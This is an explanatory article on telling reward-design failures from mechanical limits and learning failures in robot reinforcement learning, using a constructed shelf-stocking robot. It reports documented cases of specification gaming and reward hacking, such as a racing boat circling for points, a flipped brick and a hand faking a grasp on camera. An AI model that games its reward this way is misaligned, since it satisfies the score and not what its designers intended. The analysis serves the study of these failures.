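# Telling reward-design failures from mechanical limits in robots

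## A robot, a reward and an empty top shelf

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that scores the machine's behaviour, and a training program adjusts that behaviour to raise the score. Roboticists use the method for walking, grasping and other movements that are hard to program by hand. When a robot trained this way fails at its job, the fault may lie in the rule, which can give high scores to the wrong behaviour, or in the hardware, such as an arm that is too short or a motor that is too weak. Training may also have ended before the robot found a movement that its body allows. These faults can look the same to an observer, but each needs a different repair.

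In this constructed example, a shelf-stocking robot stands in front of a rack with shelves at 0.5 m, 1.2 m and 2.0 m. Its shoulder is 1.0 m above the floor and its arm is 0.7 m long. A delivery of 100 boxes arrives, with 35 labelled for the low shelf, 35 for the middle and 30 for the top. The designers' intended objective is for every box to be on the shelf named on its label. The designed reward, which is the rule they actually write, gives 1 point for each box resting on any shelf, regardless of its label.

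After training, the robot puts 95 boxes on the low shelf, drops the other five, and leaves the top shelf empty. The five dropped boxes happen to have low-shelf labels, so only 30 of the 100 boxes are where they belong. The robot still scores 95 out of a possible 100 under the designed reward.

### How the robot came to do this

A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to turn what it senses into motor commands. The shelf robot senses camera images and its joint angles, and it sends motor commands many times a second. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. Before training, those numbers are arbitrary, so the arm flails.

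The *dynamics* are the probabilities that a command will lead to each possible outcome, given the robot's body and surroundings. For example, when the gripper closes on a box, the box might stay in the gripper nine times out of ten and slip once. The weight of the boxes, the height of the shelves and the length of the arm all belong to the dynamics. Arm length is included, even though the arm is part of the robot, because the theory separates the dynamics from what the policy can change at will, and no motor command can lengthen the arm.

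The *reward function* is the rule that gives a number to what the robot does. Real ones often have several parts. For a simulated walking robot, a standard reward combines points for staying up and for moving forward with a penalty for control effort, an example that *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses to illustrate rewards that people write by hand. The shelf robot's reward has a single part. Training tries to make the expected total large, which here means the sum, over all 100 boxes, of the probability that each box ends up on some shelf. (Many systems count later points for slightly less than earlier ones. The shelf robot's reward does not.)

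In each round of training, the robot attempts a delivery, and the training program adds up the points and changes the policy so that commands that came before high totals become more likely. Nobody shows the robot a correct movement, and the score rates an attempt without showing what a better one would have looked like. The robot therefore has to *explore*, which means trying movements other than the best it has found so far.

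Suppose that early in training a clumsy reach for the low shelf succeeds 4 times in 10 and a reach for the middle shelf once in 10. The expected reward is 0.4 points for the first and 0.1 for the second, regardless of the box's label, so the training program shifts the policy towards the low shelf. With more practice there, the robot's success rate climbs to 0.95. The middle shelf gets fewer and fewer attempts, so its rate stays near 0.1. The gap widens until almost every box goes on the low shelf.

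A team using reinforcement learning can get this far without noticing that the arm is short, because the method does not require anyone to compare the arm's length with the height of the top shelf. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, contrasts reinforcement learning, which emphasizes learning from interaction and experience, with optimal control, a neighbouring discipline that traditionally begins with a mathematical model of the machine. An engineer who starts from such a model has to write down the arm's length first. In reinforcement learning, the length may be recorded only in a simulator file, or not at all.

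### Three explanations for one empty shelf

One explanation is the reward. The robot gets the same reward for a box on the low shelf as for one on the top shelf, and the low shelf is easier. With a 1.5 m arm and the same reward, it would have no reason to use the extra length.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 failures of this kind, in which a system satisfied the letter of its objective without achieving the outcome its designers wanted. In one case from 2017, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blamed the task specification and found no flaw in the learning algorithm.

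Machine-learned rewards still have this problem. *CriticHack* (2026) compared robot policies trained on the same drawer task, with the same layout and learning algorithm but different rewards. Under several learned rewards, which score the robot's behaviour from images, the robot succeeded more often after training but also acted on the wrong object more often. Under a reward based on the true outcome, only the success rate rose. The reward caused the extra errors, since nothing else differed. The shelf robot's situation is similar, but with a wrong shelf instead of a wrong object.

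The robot's body is another explanation for the empty top shelf. With its arm pointing straight up, the robot can reach only 1.7 m above the floor, and the top shelf is at 2.0 m. Even if the designers had written a better reward, one that gave 1 point only for a box on the shelf named on its label, the top shelf would still be empty.

Even with the better reward and an arm of 1.2 m, which is long enough, the top shelf can stay empty because of how the robot learns. To place a box at 2.0 m, the robot has to grip it, lift it past two shelves without catching an edge, stretch out almost fully and let go at the right moment. An untrained policy almost never does all of this by accident, so the robot never earns the point for a top-shelf box and the training program has nothing to reinforce. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists this failure to discover a good behaviour among the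 common ways that training fails. Bista's example is a flying robot that provides network coverage. It would serve its users better in the long run if it left a crowded area for a while to recharge, but it loses points at first by leaving and may never discover the later benefit.

All three explanations predict the empty top shelf with near certainty, so it is almost useless as evidence for choosing among them. Suppose an engineer starts out 60% confident that the reward is at fault, 30% that the training is and 10% that the arm is, assuming for simplicity that exactly one of them is at fault. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence in each explanation is proportional to the old confidence multiplied by the probability of the observation under that explanation. All three of those probabilities are close to 1, so after seeing the empty shelf the engineer's confidence stays at about 60%, 30% and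 10%.

Both explanations can also be true at once. The constructed robot's reward ignores the top shelf, and its arm cannot reach it. The middle shelf is also empty, but at 1.2 m it is within the arm's length and needs another explanation.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Engineers who see a trained robot misbehave tend to change the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, among researchers who train driving systems, all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the result satisfied them. Trial and error is reasonable because a reward that matches the task exactly often gives points too rarely for a robot to learn from. Designers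 replace it with one that gives points more often, and then have to find out whether the replacement works.

If a robot's arm is too short to reach the top shelf, changing the reward won't make it put boxes there. The team raises the value of a top-shelf box from 1 point to 5, retrains the robot and finds the shelf still empty. They add a bonus for lifting boxes high and retrain, and the robot waves boxes in the air. Each failure prompts another revision, which requires another training run. Training is so slow that most reward-design tools are impractical to test in a live session with users, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). The team could spend weeks revising the reward before anyone measures whether the arm can reach the shelf.

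The tuning can also do damage. A team that begins with a sound reward and a short arm may, after enough tuning, have a bad reward as well. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Of the 30 experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they had intended. Booth and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the experts judging how good each situation was by itself, while the learning algorithm adds up points over the whole run. The shelf robot's reward has a similar flaw. A point for a box on a shelf seems reasonable when one considers that box alone, but not when one adds up the points for 95 boxes on the same shelf.

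The opposite mistake, blaming the arm when the reward is at fault, wastes money first and then time. If the team buys an arm that reaches 2.2 m but keeps the old reward, the new arm will go on filling the low shelf. The team may well conclude that the new arm is faulty too, or that the job is too hard for robots.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of trying to improve the wrong part of a learning setup. Working in simulation, they had a language model spend 30 rounds rewriting the reward, the observations (the quantities that the learner receives about its surroundings), or both. On two grid-world puzzles where poor observations were the main obstacle, rewriting only the reward led to 19% and 1% success, while rewriting both led to 99% and 85%. The reverse error showed up on a task where a simulated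 robot arm had to follow a moving point. Rewriting only the observations led to 0% success on that task, compared with 45% for rewriting both.

The body was not the obstacle in any of these tasks, so the figures apply to the hardware case only by analogy. The analogy probably understates the loss, because a search over rewards might in principle have found something that helped with the puzzles, whereas no reward can add 0.3 m to an arm. A full search on the grid-world puzzles also took only one to three hours on a graphics processor, and a team that tunes by hand or trains on a physical robot cannot expect to lose so little time. When training fails, Bista advises testing the environment before tuning anything, and for a learning robot the environment includes the arm.

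### Not trying and not able

Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, has an older, similar distinction. A system may fail because it is not trying to do what people want, or because it is not able to. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike says a system has the *capability* for a task if it could do the task, and *alignment* if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

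The shelf robot fits the "both" case at the top shelf. Its reward gives it no reason to put boxes there, and its arm could not do so anyway. "Trying" here means that training pushed the robot's policy towards one outcome rather than another, which does not require the robot to have wishes. One reader replied to Leike's essay that talk of systems which could do a task and "just decided not to" may lead non-specialists to overestimate the self-awareness of a system of equations. That is a fair warning about the wording, but the distinction between not trying and not being able still holds, because we can ask which behaviour earns the most points and whether the arm is long enough without supposing that the robot decides anything.

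The third explanation fits less neatly because "could" has two readings. The robot with the better reward and the 1.2 m arm never learned to fill the top shelf, so it cannot put a box there with its present policy, although it could with the same body and a different policy. If "could" means with the present policy, this robot has the same capability problem as one with a short arm. However, more or better training might fix this robot and would not help the short-armed one. Anyone choosing a repair needs to tell these two cases apart, which is why there are three candidate causes for the empty shelf instead of the two in the older distinction.

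Leike also points out that the distinction is hard to apply. Showing that a system is misaligned requires showing that it could have done the task, which is generally very hard to prove when the system doesn't do it. Leike's example is a customer service agent who does not answer a question. The agent may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden the agent to give it, and the caller has little chance of finding out which. A robot is a somewhat easier case because anyone can measure its arm. The measurement shows that this robot cannot reach the top shelf, but not whether it can stock the middle one, since a long enough arm may still lack the strength or grip to set down a full box at 1.2 m.

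## What counts as a mechanical limit

To stock the middle shelf, the robot needs an arm long enough to reach it, a shoulder motor strong enough to hold the box up, a gripper that fits around the box, and a camera that can find the shelf. The *reachable set* contains every outcome that some policy can produce with this body in these surroundings. A *mechanical limit* is a bound that the robot's hardware places on that set, such as the length of its arm or the strength of its motors.

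"At least one policy" includes policies that nobody has written and that no training run is likely to find, so the reachable set does not depend on the reward or the training. A single success, such as placing a box on the middle shelf, proves that the robot can do it, but even a thousand dropped boxes prove very little, because a better policy might have placed them all. To show that an outcome lies outside the set, an engineer has to rule out every policy at once, usually with geometry or physics.

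### Hard and graded limits

A mechanical limit can be *hard* or *graded*. Let p\*(o) be the highest probability of an outcome o that any policy can achieve. The limit is hard if p\*(o) = 0, as it is for a 0.7 m arm and a box on the 2.0 m shelf. It is graded if p\*(o) is above zero but low, or if the outcome takes too long or wears out the machine. For example, if the best possible policy could set an oversized box on the middle shelf only once in 20 tries, that outcome would be in the reachable set, but the robot would be too unreliable for a store to use. A claim that a robot "can't" do something should therefore include a threshold, such as a 95% success rate at one minute per box.

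Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle*, make a similar distinction using effort instead of probability. Their robot is a 23.5 kg bicycle that can jump onto a 1 m table. They define the effort of moving between two states as the smallest sum of squared motor commands over time that gets the robot from one to the other. The effort is infinite if no commands can get it there, and large but finite if it can get there with difficulty. They used an approximate version of this measure to choose the robot's joints. A joint that lets the upper body lean sideways made balancing on the rear wheel significantly easier, and a further joint added little.

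### Reach and strength

The shelf robot's gripper reaches a height of 1.7 m only when the arm points straight up, but the robot usually has to stand back a little to work at a rack. With the shoulder 0.4 m from the shelf, Pythagoras' theorem puts the gripper's maximum height at 1.0 + √(0.7² − 0.4²) = 1.57 m. The theorem also gives the farthest the shoulder can be from each shelf, which is 0.67 m for the middle one and 0.49 m for the low one. Reach therefore depends on distance as well as height, and a robot with its shoulder 0.55 m back can reach the middle shelf but not the low one.

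Some of these limits come from the robot's surroundings. For example, a kick plate along the foot of the rack might hold the robot's shoulder 0.4 m back, leaving a fourth shelf at 1.6 m out of reach by 3 cm. Without the plate, the same robot could roll closer and reach the shelf. The 2.0 m shelf is out of reach from any parking position, so the limit seems to be the arm, but a platform under the robot would also close the gap. For this reason, makers often state a robot's limits in terms of its surroundings. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*, a data sheet for a four-legged robot, lists slopes of up to 30 degrees, steps of up to 300 mm and light above 2 lux.

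Whether a robot is strong enough also depends on its pose. The *torque*, or turning force, that a weight puts on the shoulder is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. Suppose the constructed robot holds a 2 kg box at full horizontal stretch, 0.7 m from the shoulder, and its arm weighs 3 kg, with the mass centred halfway along. The box contributes 2 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 13.7 newton-metres (N·m) and the arm 3 × 9.81 × 0.35 ≈ 10.3 N·m, about 24 N·m in all. A shoulder motor that can produce only 20 N·m cannot hold the arm up.

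Suppose the box is d metres horizontally from the shoulder, with the arm's mass still centred halfway out. The torque is 9.81 × (2d + 1.5d), or about 34.3d, which is below 20 N·m when d is under about 0.58 m. If the robot stands 0.67 m from the middle shelf and reaches with a straight arm, it needs 23 N·m and fails. If it rolls forward to 0.4 m and bends its elbow, it needs about 14 N·m and has some torque left to move the box. An engineer who saw only the first attempt might wrongly conclude that the robot needs a stronger motor.

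A payload figure also assumes a particular reach, which may go unstated. With the 20 N·m motor, this arm can hold 1.4 kg at full stretch and about 3.6 kg at 0.4 m. It can also matter whether the robot has to lift the object. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, had a Spot robot handle a 15 kg tire, although the robot's peak lift capacity is 11 kg. The robot stood tires up, dragged them, rolled them and stacked them, and its software chose where the arm, legs and body would touch them. The 11 kg figure limits what the robot can lift, but moving the tire did not depend on lifting alone.

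The limit on how much a robot can carry on its back is more gradual. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* recommends a maximum of 20.43 kg and warns that performance and stability may degrade as mass is added. A tall or off-centre load may cause problems even below the maximum.

### Speed, grip, power and sensing

A motor that can produce 20 N·m at rest produces less when it spins fast. A spinning motor also acts as a generator, and the voltage it generates opposes the battery's. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) write the voltage a motor needs as (R/Kₜ)τ + ω/Kᵥ, where τ is the torque, ω is the speed of rotation, R is the electrical resistance, and Kₜ and Kᵥ are constants of the motor. The battery limits this total voltage, so any voltage used for speed is unavailable for torque. The motor also has a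 peak torque, which Shin and colleagues describe as a recommended value that keeps the windings from burning out. A motor can exceed it at some risk.

Grip depends partly on shape. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that even when the goal stays "lift the cup", a different number of fingers can change the grasp and the contacts needed for success. Suppose the shelf robot's gripper opens to 20 cm and a box measures 25 by 15 cm. The gripper can't close across the 25 cm side, but the robot can turn and grip the box across the 15 cm side. Or it might pin the box against the rack and slide it, which doesn't depend on how wide the gripper opens.

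Power limits are harder to reason about because the joints share a supply. In the small two-legged robot of *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), the battery voltage can drop from 7.4 to 6.0 V when all 14 joints draw current at once, which lowers each joint's peak torque by 19%. A movement that every joint could make alone may therefore fail when the joints move together. Bokser and colleagues' bicycle draws up to 4.5 kW when it jumps onto the table, and its voltage drops by as much as 20 V from a maximum of 58.8 V. The team raised the limit in the battery's protective software from 4,640 W for 23 milliseconds to 7,356 W for 80 milliseconds, accepting that the battery would last for fewer charging cycles. No policy could have changed that setting, so it bounded the reachable set as firmly as a gear would, even though the engineers could change it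 without replacing any hardware.

Heat limits how long a robot can keep going, and here too the way the robot moves can matter more than you would expect from a data sheet. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Unitree Go2 walk at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back. With an ordinary learned policy, it walked for 19 minutes before a motor overheated and the robot shut down. With a policy trained on a different reward, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature even though the room was warmer.

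The new reward penalised the temperatures at which the motors would eventually settle, predicted from their torques and speeds. A penalty on the current temperature would have taught the policy little, because a training attempt lasts seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 W warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds but raises its final temperature by roughly 20 degrees. The resulting policy walked on straighter legs, which put less torque on the lower leg joints. The first policy's 19 minutes of endurance therefore depended on its gait, though an observer could easily have mistaken it for a limit of the motors.

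Once heat is under control, the battery limits the robot's range, and gait and hardware both affect how far a charge goes. RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korean university KAIST, has run a full marathon on one charge. According to Krywko, in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, its makers gave it lighter legs, more efficient motor electronics and a bigger battery, and trained it to set its feet down softly without slipping. A person steered it, and the lead researcher expects more autonomy to use more power.

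Sensing belongs on the list because a policy can respond only to what the robot senses. If the shelf robot had a 1.2 m arm that could reach every shelf, but every label faced away from its camera, all the boxes would look alike to it. With the boxes arriving in random order, it could average at most 35 correct out of 100, which it would get by putting them all on the low shelf. It could still sort the whole delivery correctly by luck, with a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵, so without a threshold the definition would count a perfect delivery as reachable.

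### How fast can Spot run?

A robot's published top speed can be far from its mechanical limit. Boston Dynamics lists 1.6 m/s as Spot's "max nominal speed", which it determines under nominal conditions. The figure describes a product running its default controller, and the company does not present it as the fastest the hardware could go. A seller can have good reasons to keep a robot below its hardware's top speed. For example, Spot's depth cameras have a range of about 2 m, which leaves 1.25 seconds to react at 1.6 m/s and less than 0.4 seconds at 5.2 m/s.

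In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement controller in simulation and ran it on the real robot. Their first policy sustained about 3.7 m/s, more than twice the default speed. But the real motors delivered less torque than the simulator predicted, the legs swung forward too slowly, and the joints overshot their targets.

The team suspected the simulator's model of the joints. They chose eight numbers to correct, two for joint friction and six for the curve that relates a motor's torque to its speed. To fit them, they ran four series of commands on the real robot, five times each, and recorded its joint positions, joint speeds and motor commands. A search program then tried ten sets of values in each of 100 rounds to find the set that made the simulated records most like the real ones. The search raised the estimate of maximum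 torque from 70 to 97 N·m. The fitted friction was more than 20 times as high in the knees as in the hips.

Miller and colleagues then trained a new policy in the corrected simulator, with only minor changes to the reward weights. On an outdoor running track, the same hardware sustained 5.2 m/s. The gait had moments with all four feet off the ground, which earlier policies had not achieved on the real robot. The reward changes may explain some of the gain, but the corrected simulator clearly explains most of it, because its new values were the main change and its simulated joints then matched the real ones much more closely.

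By the definition above, 5.2 m/s was already in Spot's reachable set when the robot was still walking at 1.6 m/s. The 5.2 m/s run is the fastest so far, and the set may include higher speeds. Both learned policies had trouble producing enough backward torque in the knees as the legs swung, which Miller and colleagues attribute to limits on power distribution that their simulator left out. Power is therefore a likely candidate for the next limit, though how much it reduces speed is not yet known.

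### When the body breaks

Damage is a good test of the definition because it changes the body but not the policy. Suppose a knee motor in a four-legged robot fails and the robot falls over. The reachable set cannot have grown, since the healthy robot could have moved the same way by sending that motor no power. It may have shrunk far less than the fall suggests, because the old policy relied on that knee and another policy may be able to walk without it.

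*Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) recounts how Cully and colleagues got damaged robots to adapt quickly in 2015 by searching a repertoire of precomputed behaviours. More recent methods include faults in training. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), Gravina, Rossini and colleagues trained a policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot by weakening a random joint at a random moment in each simulated attempt. They first cut the joint to 25% of its strength, then lowered that towards zero as the policy improved. The policy received no signal showing which joint had failed, so it had to infer the fault from its last few sensor readings.

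After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, the damaged leg could still help with balance by using its other joints. "A dead leg motor" is therefore too coarse a description of a mechanical limit, since the abilities the robot loses depend on which motor in the leg fails. The designers also exempted faulty legs from the reward for setting each foot down in rhythm, so that the robot would not lose points for contacts it could no longer make.

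Gravina and colleagues tested the real robot only on flat ground, where it kept walking after a rear knee motor lost power. This shows that the damaged robot is physically able to walk on three legs on a flat floor. It also handled stairs and 13-degree ramps, but only in simulation, so whether it could physically do the same depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### Motions that exist only in simulation

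A simulator has its own dynamics, and so its own reachable set. If its programmers leave out a limit, that set includes motions that the real body cannot make, and training will find them if they earn a high reward.

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of simulating motor limits on KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot. They trained one policy in a simulator that capped each torque command at what the motor could deliver at its current speed, and another in a simulator without the cap. Both policies ran at 6.5 m/s in simulation. On a real treadmill, the policy trained with the cap also reached 6.5 m/s, while the other reached 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. The team also tested the effects of removing a reward for a symmetrical gait and of refitting the robot's older, heavier feet.

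| What the team left out | What kind of change this is | Best speed on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 6.5 m/s |
| Reward for a symmetrical gait | Reward | 6.0 m/s |
| Lightweight feet | Body | 5.5 m/s |
| Motor limits during training | Simulator | 4.5 m/s |

The speeds went up in steps of 0.5 m/s, and each figure is a best result. The first two rows differ by only one step, but the 2 m/s gap for the motor limits is much harder to dismiss. An error in the simulator reduced this robot's speed more than a missing reward term or a worse foot did.

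The record has since doubled from 6.5 to 13.2 m/s. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a different robot at 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors. Their motor model is stricter than the usual straight-line one, which overestimates the torque available at high speed. They stress that an accurate model keeps a policy from exploiting physically impossible motions. Much of the gain presumably comes from the robot, so comparing the two records does not show how much the stricter model helped.

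The limit missing from a simulator may lie outside the motors. A humanoid in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) learned to jump in a simulator without a battery model, and the real jump drew so much current that the robot's supply voltage collapsed. After the researchers modelled the battery and added a penalty for voltage sag to the reward, no hardware trial ended in a voltage collapse. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the simulator assumed that each joint would reach its commanded speed within a single time step. Real joints take longer, and success on the robot was 20 to 25 percentage points lower than in simulation. Adjusting how stiffly the motors followed their commands made little difference, which suggests that the assumption caused the gap.

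The shelf robot could have the same problem. Suppose its designers correct the reward but train in a simulator that does not limit shoulder torque. The policy learns to stock the middle shelf from 0.67 m away with a straight arm. The real motor cannot supply the 23 N·m this takes, so the arm sinks and the box falls. The motor looks too weak, although a bent elbow at 0.4 m would have worked. According to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), designers often respond to such mismatches by repeatedly adjusting the reward. Here they might raise the penalty for dropped boxes, but a straight arm never drops a box in their simulator, so the higher penalty would not teach the next policy to bend its elbow.

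## What counts as a reward-design failure

The constructed robot can reach the middle shelf and is strong enough to stock it. After training, it still leaves the shelf empty because its designed reward gives it no incentive to stock it.

A *reward-design failure* occurs when a robot can run at least one policy that does what its designers want, but it can also run an unwanted policy that earns, on average, at least as many points under the designed reward as the highest-scoring wanted policy.

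Suppose the robot could, with practice, place boxes on the low or middle shelf 95 times in 100. On average, it would earn 66.5 points by sorting the 70 boxes meant for those shelves and setting aside the 30 meant for the top shelf, but 95 points by putting every box on the low shelf. The designers want the boxes sorted, but their reward gives 28.5 more points for putting them all on the low shelf.

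If the designers don't mind where the 30 top-shelf boxes go, the robot could sort the other 70 and put those 30 on the low shelf, which also earns 95 points. This tie is a failure under the definition, because the reward then doesn't favour sorting, and the robot will probably learn whichever behaviour is easier to find. The tie also breaks easily, since sorting would earn only 93.25 points if the success rate on the middle shelf were 90% instead of 95%.

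Now suppose the designers give a point only for a box on the shelf named on its label. Sorting still earns 66.5 points, and putting everything on the low shelf earns 33.25. The reward now correctly ranks sorting higher, and the empty top shelf isn't a reward-design failure, since no policy could fill it with this arm.

Calling something a reward-design failure requires evidence that the wanted behaviour was possible and that an unwanted one scored at least as well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case with both, in which a boat was trained to play a racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players on average. People can finish the course with the same boat, so the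 boat's limits did not cause the failure.

### The flipped block

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the team also rewarded intermediate steps, including grasping, which they judged by the brick's height above the table. In one version, they measured that height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it.

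Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as based on the height of the red block's bottom face. If so, flipping the block scores about the same as stacking it and is much easier, which explains the flip. The bottom face is one block-height above the table when the red block sits on a blue block of the same size, and about as high when the red block lies upside down on the table. They suggest that a fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

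Someone who saw only the flipping might suspect that the gripper was too clumsy to stack. Popov and colleagues trained the same simulated arm under four other rewards, all starting with both bricks on the table:

| What earned points | What the arm learned |
| --- | --- |
| Stacking (1) | No success at the full task |
| Grasping (0.25), stacking (1) | Grasping, slowly |
| Reaching the brick (0.125), grasping (0.25), stacking (1) | Grasping, much sooner, but no stacking |
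| All of these, plus points that rose smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and the brick neared its place | The full task |

Their trained policies later stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. This is about as strong as evidence can be that the arm's body didn't cause the earlier failure, because the same arm succeeded in the same simulator. It doesn't show that the physical arm they modelled could do as well, but the brick-flipping happened in the simulator.

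Popov and colleagues also saw the arm grasp the brick and then not let go. Letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. This is a reward-design failure if holding the brick until time ran out earned at least as much in total as stacking it. If stacking earned more, the reward ranked the two behaviors correctly, but training got stuck before the arm learned to stack.

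### The hand that seemed to grasp

Designers who can't write down what they want can ask people to judge behavior instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from the answers. If it gives one clip a total of A points and the other B, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ). Training adjusts the points so that these predictions fit the answers.

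If people choose one clip nine times in ten, the formula makes its total reward ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the other clip's. If they choose each clip equally often, the totals are equal. Two behaviours that look the same on camera therefore get about the same reward, even if only one completes the task.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video because the people judging could not tell how far away the hand was. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and reported that this dealt with the problem.

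The evidence that the robot was physically able to do the task is weaker here than in the block case. The repair changed what the judges could see but not the hand, which suggests that the hand could grasp. But OpenAI gives no success rate for grasping after the repair. A hand too weak to hold the object might have learned the same trick, since pretending would have been its highest-scoring option. This is probably a reward-design failure, but to be sure, we would want to see the same hand pick something up.

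Christiano and colleagues report a clearer case from the video game Pong. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. When comparisons continued throughout training, it played about as well as a program trained on the game's own score. The paddle was the same in both cases, so its limits can't explain the failure to score.

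Automatic judges have not removed the problem. In the drawer experiments of *CriticHack*, the learned reward Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen opening of the wrong drawer only about 54% of the time, close to chance. In tests on a physical arm, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before the extra training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the true outcome. Training on the true outcome also raised the rate of opening the right drawer from 10.8% to 20%. That rate is still poor, but it shows that the arm could do the task and that the extra wrong-drawer openings came from the reward.

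### When the ranking is right and teaches nothing

A reward can also fail to teach the robot anything, without misleading it. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that watches video of a robot, writes out its reasoning about what has changed, and estimates progress towards a goal on a scale from −100 to 100. They used these estimates as the only reward for robots that began with random movements. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, across four simulators and a real robot. With rewards from GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, they did so on 7.

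For each failed task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the success the model perceived with the robot's true success. They called the failure reward hacking if perceived success was high and true success low, and *signal-limited* if both were low, meaning the reward was too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro were reward hacking. These models mistook a gripper near an object for a grasp, much as OpenAI's human judges had in 2017. In a manual review of 100 runs across all the models, this kind of false success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 9% of SOLE-R1's.

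Most of SOLE-R1's failures came from its reward signal. The robot would hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly while the estimated progress stayed low. Often the model had failed to detect a brief event, such as a latch coming free, so the robot received no reward for real progress.

In a case like this, the reward may rank behaviours correctly. Suppose the shelf robot has a 1.2 m arm, which can reach every shelf, and earns one point if all 100 boxes are on the right shelves and nothing otherwise. A more reliable robot always has a higher expected score, so this reward ranks behaviours just as the designers would. But a robot that gets each box right 40% of the time would earn the point about once in 10⁴⁰ deliveries. Improving to 50% would make no detectable difference to its score in any training run. Even at 95% per box, it would earn the point about once in 170 deliveries.

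A reward-design failure occurs when the reward ranks the robot's possible behaviours wrongly. This reward ranks them correctly, so it is bad only in the wider sense that training can't turn it into the wanted behaviour. When the ranking is right and the wanted behaviour is possible but training doesn't find it, the result is a learning failure.

The narrow sense is more useful, though the wide sense has some merit. Engineers often fix a learning failure by changing the reward, usually by adding points for intermediate steps (*reward shaping*), so it seems natural to say that the old reward was at fault. But changing the reward can create a ranking failure that wasn't there before. In the work of Popov and colleagues, the arm learned nothing from a stacking-only reward when each attempt began with both bricks on the table. When attempts began partway through successful runs by an already trained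 controller, the same reward produced reliable stacking in every training run, so it had been ranking behaviours correctly all along. Adding points for grasping led to the flipped brick.

A reward that misranks behaviours can be hard to distinguish from one that gives the robot too little to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues found that the estimated rewards tracked the true ones poorly in many of SOLE-R1's signal-limited failures, so some of those rewards may have had both problems. A robot with a good reward but an arm that is too short would probably also show low perceived and low true success. This pattern therefore makes reward hacking unlikely but doesn't rule out a mechanical limit.

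A broader comparison also suggests that a reward model can rank runs well without being good at teaching a robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked whole runs well enough for someone to pick out the good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores, which a learning robot would rely on, matched how much of the run had passed more closely than the actual state of the task. Liang and colleagues note that a policy's success depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together, so a failed training run is weak evidence against the reward.

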